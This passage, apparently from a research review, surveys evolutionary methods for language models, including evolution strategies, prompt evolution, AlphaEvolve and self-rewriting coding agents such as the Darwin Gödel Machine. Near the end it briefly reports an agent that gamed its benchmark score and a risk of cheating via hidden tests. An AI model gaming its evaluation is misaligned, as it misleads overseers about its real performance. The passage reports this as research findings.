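| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 35% | 23% |

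For the Llama model, the first two groups report similar results for ES, but their GRPO results differ by a factor of more than two. Much of ES's original advantage therefore probably came from a weak GRPO baseline, and the safest reading is that the two methods perform about equally on tasks like these. By March 2026, the laboratory behind the first result itself described ES as competitive with reinforcement learning on mathematics, in Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026).

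ES and GRPO differ in their side effects. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless they added a strong enough penalty for straying from the original model. ES needed no penalty. Their explanation is that ES raises the average score of many models with slightly different weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights gains little. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task.

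However, ES changes far more of the model than the task requires. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, after training on four tasks in turn, the ES model had moved 94 times as far from its starting weights as the GRPO model. Most of this movement is a random walk, whose squared length is about α²dT/N for d weights, T rounds and N offspring. Dailey and colleagues calculate that a seven-billion-weight model with 30 offspring moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of useful movement. Like genetic drift, this random walk is weaker in larger populations.

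The random walk can weaken abilities the model already has. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw an older skill decline by about 10% during ES training, and it kept declining after the new skill had stopped improving.

Researchers still disagree about how large a population ES needs. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct ES is "ineffective and unstable" in a space of billions of dimensions because almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the useful one, and it proposes searching a much smaller space. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse in later training with 8 or 16 offspring per round but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the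 choice between 16 and 64 mattered much less.

In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) got improvements with a population of only two, and they attribute most small-population failures to how programs normalise scores. Programs usually subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, which turns any two unequal scores into +1 and −1. The parent then moves as far when the scores differ by one lucky answer as when they differ by a hundred answers.

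Small populations may work because many small changes to a large pretrained model's weights are useful. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and the larger the model, the more often noise improved it. Most of these variants got better at one task and worse at others. Gan and Isola then made thousands of random variants, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. This method isn't evolution, because it selects variants but never produces a second generation, yet it mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and ES.

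At the other extreme, Sarkar and colleagues ran populations of up to 1,048,576. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each table of weights from a few short lists of numbers, so that all the offspring can share most of their calculations. With the largest population, it trained a small language model from scratch that predicted text better than a similar-sized one trained by backpropagation (3.40 against 3.58 bits per byte, where lower is better), but EGGROLL used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. They also fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights, raising its score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, halved the number of tests needed for each direction of noise. With a 14-billion-weight model and the same training time, their version scored 7.9 points higher than EGGROLL on school mathematics problems.

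### Population-based training

Unlike ES, population-based training keeps lineages. A program trains several networks at once by ordinary gradient methods, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. From time to time, the program compares the networks' scores. In the "exploit" step of *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), it replaces a poor performer's weights and settings with copies of a better one's. In the "explore" step, it changes the copied settings, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2. A network at 40% accuracy might receive the weights and the learning rate of 0.002 from a network at 60%, and the program might then change that rate to 0.0024. Training continues from the copied weights.

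The copied weights contain everything the better network has learned, so offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life, as Lamarck thought organisms did. In the Price equation, the gradient training between copies corresponds to the transmission term and the replacement of poor performers to the selection term.

The method helped train systems that played the video games Quake III and StarCraft II at a high level, but researchers rarely used it on language models until recently. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train populations of eight models with 4 or 9 billion weights. Because scores on small tests are noisy, they made replacement rare. Only models in the bottom quarter could change. Those far behind the best model copied another model's weights, while those closer to it changed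 only their settings. A model that copied weights also took each setting at random from either its own previous settings or the donor's, a form of crossover, and the settings then mutated.

They compared this with eight independent runs that used the same computing power. On logic puzzles, the average accuracy near the end of training was:

| Method | Well-chosen starting settings | Poor starting settings |
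|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and mutation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

When the starting settings were poor, copying alone produced most of the improvement, because models whose training had collapsed could restart from ones that were still training well. Mutation added another six points in that case, but nothing when the settings were already good. Xu and colleagues also trained new models from scratch with a population's final settings. These did better than models with the original settings but not as well as the population, so part of the benefit must have come from the inherited weights or from changing the settings during training.

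*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes how population based training can hurt later performance by selecting for short-term gains. Good hand-made schedules usually keep the learning rate high for much of the training, but lowering it tends to improve accuracy quickly, so selection may favor lowering it too early.

Population-based training has a population, variation, inheritance and selection, but the networks don't copy themselves. In Xu and colleagues' system, which has no central coordinator, the training program around each model reads the other models' scores from shared storage and decides whether to overwrite its own model. The model itself only solves puzzles. It has no part in the copying and would train just as well without it.

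### Evolved learning rules

Esteban Real, Chen Liang, David So and Quoc Le of Google evolved the learning procedure itself in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). Each genome was a short program with three parts, which set up a memory, made a prediction and learned from the result. The search began with empty programs and built them up from basic mathematical operations. In each round, it drew several candidates at random, copied the best one, randomly changed the copy and deleted the oldest member of the population. Because even an excellent candidate was eventually deleted, a design could last only if its copies kept scoring well.

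The search scored each candidate program by using it to train a model on small image-recognition tasks and then testing the model on new images. Over many generations, it rediscovered linear models, then small neural networks that learned by backpropagation, and then known refinements such as averaging the weights over the course of training. Offspring inherited their parents' way of learning but not what their parents had learned, so in this respect they resemble animals more than the networks in population-based training do. The mutations were random, and most of them broke the program. Later researchers reduced this problem by having language models write the changes.

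### Evolutionary model merging

Merging combines finished models, whereas the methods above score networks on a task and improve them by small changes or training. Suppose two developers have fine-tuned the same base model, one for mathematics and one for Romanian. A certain weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in the mathematics model and 0.8 in the Romanian one. A merge that takes 70% of the first change and 50% of the second sets this weight to 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.18, and applies the same percentages to every other weight.

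In evolutionary merging, the genome is the recipe, here the two numbers 0.7 and 0.5. A more detailed recipe may have separate numbers for each layer of the network. The program creates a population of recipes, builds and tests the model each one describes, and mutates or crosses the best recipes. This search is far smaller than one over billions of weights, but a recipe can only recombine what the parents contain.

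Merging works because the parent models were fine-tuned from the same base model, so their parts are still in matching places. The parts of networks trained from different random starts don't line up, which is the problem NEAT solved by numbering connections. Hoy and colleagues tested merging on the ES and GRPO models, which had moved very different distances from their common base. They mixed the two sets of weights in several proportions, and the mixtures performed about as well as the originals or better.

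*Model Merging* (2026) describes merges of an English-language mathematics model with versions of Mistral 7B fine-tuned for Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese. The evolved merges solved translated school mathematics problems 10–20% more accurately than either parent, with no further training. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) describes a method that breeds the merged models themselves. It adds competition between models to the evolutionary search, which preserves variety, and attraction, which pairs models with complementary strengths.

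A merged model can have two parents and inherit skills from both, so merging is the closest of these methods to sexual reproduction. The program still chooses the parents, mixes the weights and runs the tests, while people supply the models and the benchmark. *Model Merging* rates the technique as highly useful for combining openly available models but less useful in commercial production. Developers of the largest models seldom have separately specialised versions to combine.

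### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

A fitness function can also lead a search away from the solution. For example, networks that steer a robot through a maze might score higher the shorter the robot's straight-line distance to the exit. If a dead end lies just behind the exit wall, networks that steer the robot into it score well and soon fill the population. The correct route starts by leading away from the exit, so the first steps along it lower the score. Researchers call such a problem deceptive, a term that here doesn't refer to deceiving a human evaluator.

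Novelty search drops the objective. The program keeps an archive of past behaviours, here the places where robots have ended up, and chooses as parents the robots that end up far from all of them. Robots that reach the dead end are favoured only while it is new. After that, robots that go elsewhere have more offspring, including those on the roundabout route, and one of them may reach the exit even though the program never rewarded getting closer to it. According to *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), novelty search can beat a search for performance on deceptive problems but works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large, because it then contains endless new behaviours that are useless.

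MAP-Elites, the method that the 2015 paper introduced, brings the score back but restricts competition to solutions of the same kind. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) sets out the procedure:

1. People choose some features, and the program divides their possible values into a grid of cells.
2. It scores a set of random solutions and places each in the cell that matches its features.
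3. It picks a random occupant of the grid, copies and mutates it, and scores the result.
4. The new solution takes its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the occupant.

The program repeats the last two steps many times. With walking robots, the features might be weight and number of legs, and the score might be speed. A light four-legged robot that walks at 0.5 metres per second replaces one of the same kind that walks at 0.4. A heavy two-legged robot that walks at only 0.1 also survives if no faster robot occupies its cell. Its descendants may be fast, or may move into other cells and replace the robots there. *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) describes such solutions as stepping stones across a deceptive search space. An ordinary genetic algorithm would probably have deleted the slow robot in its first few rounds.

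Quality-diversity methods seek both variety and high scores. Their original purpose was to overcome deceptive problems, but *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) notes that designers now also use them to see a range of good options. Offspring inherit a parent's design or weights with small changes, as in a genetic algorithm, and the program does all the copying, mutating and sorting into an archive. The archive differs from a living population in that a design can stay in its cell for thousands of rounds without reproducing and then become a parent. Agents that rewrite their own code have used archives of this kind.

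People also keep some control over searches described as having "no objective". In novelty search they decide what counts as a different behaviour, and in MAP-Elites they choose the features that define the grid. If researchers had measured the maze robots by how often they turned instead of where they ended up, novelty search would have filled its archive with robots that spun in place in different ways.

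## Experiments in which language models propose the mutations

Most random changes to a computer program break it, as they did in AutoML-Zero. Programmers can write more sensible mutation rules, but such rules are hard to design and usually suit only one kind of problem. A language model trained on large amounts of code and text can propose the changes instead. The surrounding program gives the model a parent, often with its score, and prompts it for a better version.

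In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems that work this way. They picked 36 programs that were each the best their run had found so far, and sent the prompt that produced each one to a language model ten more times. In the median case, all ten replies were working programs that the scoring code accepted. Hardly any had the same text as the original program, but in the median case they reached 76% of its score. Much of the gain was therefore already available from the prompt, and the winning program was one of many that could have won.

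Mutations proposed by a language model are directed, unlike mutations in DNA. The model receives the task and some earlier results, and its proposals reflect what its training data contained about similar problems.

Directed variation can also be repetitive. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the language model added were exact copies of lines the same lineage had deleted, usually about five rounds earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues found that this share grew in 118 of the 121 runs. Random mutation would almost never rebuild a whole deleted line.

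### Prompts that evolve

In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2024) evolved the instructions that a language model receives along with a question. Each member of their population has two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model uses the first task-prompt to work on the question and the second to turn its working into an answer. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for changing task-prompts, such as "Change this instruction to make it more fun".

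To create a task-prompt for the first generation, the program joins a random mutation-prompt, a random "thinking style" (for example, "Let's think step by step") and a short description of the problem. The language model's reply becomes the task-prompt, and the mutation-prompt stays attached to it. The program then repeats this loop for 20 to 30 generations:

1. It pairs up the 50 members of the population at random.
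2. It scores each member on 100 random training questions.
3. In each pair, it overwrites the loser with a copy of the winner.
4. It changes the copy with one of nine mutation operators, which it picks at random.

The standard operator sends the model the mutation-prompt M followed by the task-prompt P, and the reply becomes the new task-prompt: P′ = LLM(M + P). Another operator first changes the mutation-prompt itself: M′ = LLM(H + M), where H is the fixed instruction "Please summarize and improve the following instruction". The program immediately uses M′ to change the task-prompt. A mutation-prompt has no score of its own and spreads only if the task-prompts paired with it do well, much as a gene that raises the mutation rate can spread along with a beneficial mutation.

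Some operators use more than one parent. The program may show the model a list of the population's prompts, or the past champions of a lineage, and ask it to continue the list. A member also has a 10% chance of receiving a task-prompt from another member, a simple form of crossover. In an operator that Fernando and colleagues call Lamarckian, the program gives the model a correct worked answer and asks for an instruction that could have led to it.

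In early trials, the language model that mutated the prompts seemed unable to interpret their scores and simply copied entries from the list. When the program listed the prompts from worst to best, the model's new prompts were too similar to the last one. Fernando and colleagues got more varied offspring by keeping that order but telling the model that the list ran from best to worst.

They tested the system with PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest:

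| Test | Hand-written "step by step" prompt | 2,000 prompts without evolution | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.5% | 65.5% | 83.9% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 37.4% | 57.9% | 62.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.9% | 81.9% | 85.4% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 86.7% | 87.0% | 90.2% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The middle column shows an early test of whether evolution does better than repeated sampling. A population of 50 over 20 to 30 generations needs 1,000 to 1,500 evaluations, so the method without evolution had plenty of candidates. Evolution added 18.4 points on GSM8K but no more than 4.3 on any of the other seven benchmarks.

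The best prompt for GSM8K was little more than the word "SOLUTION". An expert would be unlikely to have thought of it, so the scoring mattered more than the model's foresight. But the search still depended on what people wrote at the start. The final score on GSM8K was 66.6% with a poor description of the problem and 57.7% with a misleading one. A typical run took about 12 hours and fed the model roughly 300 million tokens (word fragments).

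The textbook chapter *Synergies with Generative AI* describes EvoPrompt, a simpler method that starts from prompts people wrote. It gives the model a fixed instruction to cross two parent prompts and then mutate the result. If one parent contains an instruction to identify the sentiment of a text and the other an instruction to return the label "negative" or "positive", the child may contain both. On 22 difficult tasks, EvoPrompt improved GPT-3.5's scores by an average of 2.5%, or 3.5% in a version that builds new prompts from the differences between old ones.

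A newer system, GEPA, has the model write lessons from earlier attempts in ordinary language, then uses them to guide the next change. A written lesson can explain why a prompt failed, which a score alone cannot. GEPA's developers claim in their paper's title that this method can outperform reinforcement learning. The system also works on code, and was one of the four that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded.

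### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a small language model to evolve a single Python function, usually 10 to 20 lines long, and needed millions of samples from the model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor of the same name, which evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. FunSearch could only use tests that ran within 20 minutes on one processor, whereas AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test one candidate. AlphaEvolve also benefits from larger language models, which FunSearch did not.

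A person starts the process by writing a program that works, however badly, and marking the parts that may change. The person also writes the scoring function and can add background such as equations or research papers. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle, with many copies of it running at once:

1. **Program store:** A database supplies a parent and several other past programs as inspiration.
2. **Prompt:** The controlling program combines them with their scores and some instructions.
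3. **Edit:** A language model replies with passages of code to find and the text to replace them with.
4. **Scoring:** The controller applies the edit and tests the child, often on easy cases first so that it can drop failures early.
5. **Storage:** Promising children go into the database with their scores and can become parents.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier. The parent program's classifier labels 86.2% of images correctly, and the prompt also includes an earlier program that scored 79.6%. The model proposes doubling the network from three blocks of layers to six and adding a penalty on large weights so that the bigger network still works on new images. Each change requires several matching edits, which a random mutation would almost never make together.

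AlphaEvolve's database combines a version of MAP-Elites with "islands", partly separate populations that stop one successful design from taking over all of them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and complexity as features that can keep the population varied. AlphaEvolve originally used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. It can also evolve parts of its own prompts in a separate database, much as Promptbreeder evolves mutation-prompts.

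In mathematics, AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for the answer, rather than evolving the answer directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and starts from the best answer that the previous best program found. A new program therefore inherits an answer as well as code, much as networks in population-based training inherit learned weights. Early programs in a run tend to be good at making large improvements to a crude answer, and later ones at making fine adjustments.

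### Results in mathematics and computing

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Through 15 successive mutations, AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving compounds in larger matrices, because each entry can itself be a smaller matrix. A 1,024×1,024 matrix allows five levels of this nesting, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

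Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 spheres in 11 dimensions to all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. An article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*, reports that AlphaEvolve later raised the lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers by one each. One of them, R(3,13), is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either three who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers. AlphaEvolve raised its lower bound from 60 to 61.

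Other methods have since beaten some of AlphaEvolve's 2025 records. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, list three. AlphaEvolve packed 26 circles into a unit square with radii summing to 2.63586, and the open system ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598. Several methods slightly improved AlphaEvolve's bound on the ratio between the largest and smallest distances in a set of points. AlphaEvolve's bound for an inequality in Fourier analysis was lowered from 0.3521 to 0.3482. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

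The practical results are easier to value. Google's data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still free, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula that ranks machines for each new job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job would use half of both on one machine, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On a machine with four times as much free memory, m is 0.125 and the score is −4.875. The first machine ranks higher because the job would use its processor capacity and memory evenly. Engineers tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across all of Google's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of computing resources.

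AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Such work usually takes experts weeks, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), or several months, according to Novikov and colleagues. Another evolved program made part of a model's calculations 32% faster on GPUs. The system also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, though other design tools found the same improvement independently.

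### Evolution against repeated sampling

Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that always gave the language model the original program, which amounts to asking many times and keeping the best reply. With the same computing budget, this version did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helped on those two tasks, but the comparison did not test whether the elaborate rules for choosing parents helped.

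Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods. In random sampling, the model writes many independent programs. In sequential sampling, it writes a batch, then writes another after receiving a random selection of the earlier programs that ran without errors. Neither method prefers high-scoring parents, and the program simply picks the best result at the end. Each method had $20 per problem for the language model. AlphaEvolve's results are included for reference, although its budget was probably much higher:

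| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
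| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better. None of the $20 runs came close to AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres.

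The same group found similar results on other tasks. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems, with 50 candidates per problem. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit, but random sampling beat it in only two.

They also tested the design of agents that answer competition mathematics questions, where ShinkaEvolve and random sampling were indistinguishable. Both did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had mostly selected agents that were lucky on a small, noisy test, so their high scores did not carry over to new questions.

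Other evidence favors evolutionary search. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared methods for writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs, with 64 proposals per run from the same model. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Sequential sampling already includes inheritance, because later programs build on earlier ones, so its success is evidence only against complicated selection. Inheritance seems to help when a good solution takes several steps, as in the competitions and the network task, but the evidence for elaborate ways of choosing parents is much weaker.

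Pelleriti and colleagues' records also suggest that few rounds in a typical run build toward its best program. Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program was usually only four to six generations from the starting program. Most of the other rounds produced dead-end branches. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings, though structural changes and edits for efficiency were more likely to raise the score.

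In 15 cases, Pelleriti and colleagues took a program from the middle of a mathematics run and tuned its numbers with a standard optimisation method. With only 24 tests per program, the tuning matched or beat the run's final result in 13 cases. For these problems, the language model had often found a good structure well before the end of the run, and the tuning method could have made the later improvements with less computation.

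### What people supply

Reformulating a problem can improve results more than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. This human-designed formulation led to an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

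The hints in a prompt also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's developers spent only about $12 on the run that packed circles, but their prompt gave the best known result, suggested placing larger circles near the centre and named suitable software. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best packing in all three runs. When Gideoni and colleagues removed most of the hints, it did so in only one of three.

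AlphaEvolve's users have to do the same work. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users of the commercial version supply working code and the measures for judging it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. The method's main limit is that somebody must be able to write an automatic test, which rules out much of experimental science.

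### Programs that evolve and models that do not

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as one that "mimics natural selection". The evolved programs meet Lewontin's conditions, but like the bit strings in a genetic algorithm, they play no part in their own copying.

The language model usually stays the same throughout, like the enzyme in Spiegelman's test tube, which did not evolve along with the RNA. Mutations improve mostly when people replace the model with a newer one. There are partial exceptions. Novikov and colleagues mention a system that keeps training its language model during the search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent edit its own instruction files, but the underlying language model does not change.

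The Gemini result is a more interesting exception, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and found code that speeds up Gemini's training. A 1% saving would end a 100-day training run a day sooner. However, the evolved code only determines how to divide a large calculation into pieces that suit the hardware, without changing the calculation itself. The next model is finished a little earlier or more cheaply, but it inherits no new trait from the program that helped to train it.

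People also connect the steps of this loop. Engineers chose the code to improve, set running time as the score and put the result into use, and Google decides when to train another model and what to train it on. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate and say each turn of the loop takes months. They suggest training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current one. That would put some of the results of evolution into the weights of the model that proposes the mutations, so later searches would start from better proposals.

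## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

In AlphaEvolve, a language model separate from the evolving programs proposes each change to them. A coding agent, by contrast, is a program that edits programs, so it can edit its own code. If an edit makes the agent better at editing, its next edit may be better too.

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify its own problem-solving rules. Its user had to interpret the results and discard the unproductive rules.

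### From proof to testing

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. The machine rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the change will increase its expected utility, meaning its average success at its assigned goal. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, point out that the original theory gives the machine a single life with no repeated trials. Searching for proofs therefore leaves it less time to pursue its goal.

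Proving in advance that a code change will improve a real AI system is not feasible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may hinder the agent in another. The paper's system therefore tests changes instead of requiring proof that they help. It lets an agent change its own code, gives the new version a set of programming tasks and records the score.

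### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent was a small Python program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration then produced one new agent:

1. **Parent selection:** The surrounding program picks an agent from the archive.
2. **Diagnosis:** A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the agent failed and proposes one general improvement.
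3. **Self-editing:** The agent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code.
4. **Testing:** The program gives the new agent benchmark tasks in stages.
5. **Admission:** The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent with score a and n working offspring has this weight in parent selection:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

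The first factor rises with the score and the second falls with the number of offspring. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four offspring has a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no offspring has a weight of 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the program is 2.7 times as likely to pick it. Even an agent with a low score has some chance of being picked.

Testing starts with ten tasks, which mainly check that the agent can still edit code. Agents that pass try 50 more. On the main benchmark, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two tries another 140. Testing in stages limits the money spent on weak agents.

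A new agent enters the archive if it can produce offspring of its own, even if it does not beat its parent. The excluded agents resemble von Neumann's machines with a damaged builder or copier. Agents reproduce by editing code, and only 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still do so.

### Results and ablations

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of reported problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in six programming languages. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

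These gains came from ordinary software engineering changes. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages, instead of overwriting whole files. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. The Polyglot scores below come from the 50 tasks used during the search, on which the full system reached 38.0%:

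| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit harmed every later version built on it. Letting agents edit themselves raised scores by about ten points on each benchmark, compared with having the starting agent make all the edits. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the runs without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The runs were matched on iterations but not on spending, so some of the full system's advantage may come from extra computation. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar scores,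 averaging 40.7%.

The diagnosis step creates a risk of cheating because o1 sees the hidden tests for the failed task. The researchers inspected the agents and found no hard-coded answers. Better evidence against cheating is that the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark it had never been run on, which was twice the starting agent's score.

Changing the language model gave mixed results. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot used o3-mini for its tests, and when either Claude model replaced o3-mini, it beat the starting agent by little more than one point. Some of the evolved improvements therefore worked across models, while others mostly compensated for one model's weaknesses.

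All these scores are far below those of current agents. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the starting agent solved 68.3% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench before any evolution, and an evolved agent later solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark. The 2025 results are still useful for comparing versions of the system.

### What people fixed from outside

The agents could change their prompts, tools and workflow, but the following parts stayed the same throughout a run:

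- **The language models.** Their weights never changed, so offspring inherited new code but no new learning in the model.
- **The archive's rules.** Its contents grew, but the agents could not change what it admitted or kept.
- **Parent selection.** People wrote the formula and chose its constants.
- **The diagnosis step.** People chose the second model and wrote its instructions.
- **The benchmarks.** People chose the tasks, the tests and the rules for scoring.

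*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the agents' code and the archived variants as changeable, and the model, the code repositories and the test feedback as outside resources.

The agents do more to produce their offspring than the strings in a genetic algorithm do. A parent writes the changes that distinguish its offspring from itself, including any changes to how the offspring edits code. The surrounding program still selects the parent, gives it the task and stores the result.

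Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a small step towards their ecosystem scenario, while Boudry thinks human benchmarks still determine which agents reproduce. The first reading has some support, since no person chooses the edits and an agent needs only the ability to go on editing to be admitted. But admission only makes an agent eligible to become a parent. Among agents with equal numbers of offspring, one that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. An agent that users liked better, or that ran on more computers, would be no more likely to become a parent unless it also scored higher.

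Boudry's reading fits the 2025 experiments better, because people set the selection criteria and controlled reproduction. The benchmark also shapes the agents whether or not it measures what people want. In one experiment, an agent gamed its score.

### Judging parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing agents' scores with the best scores their descendants reached. The correlation was weak, at 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that stopped improving, and some mediocre agents had descendants that scored well.

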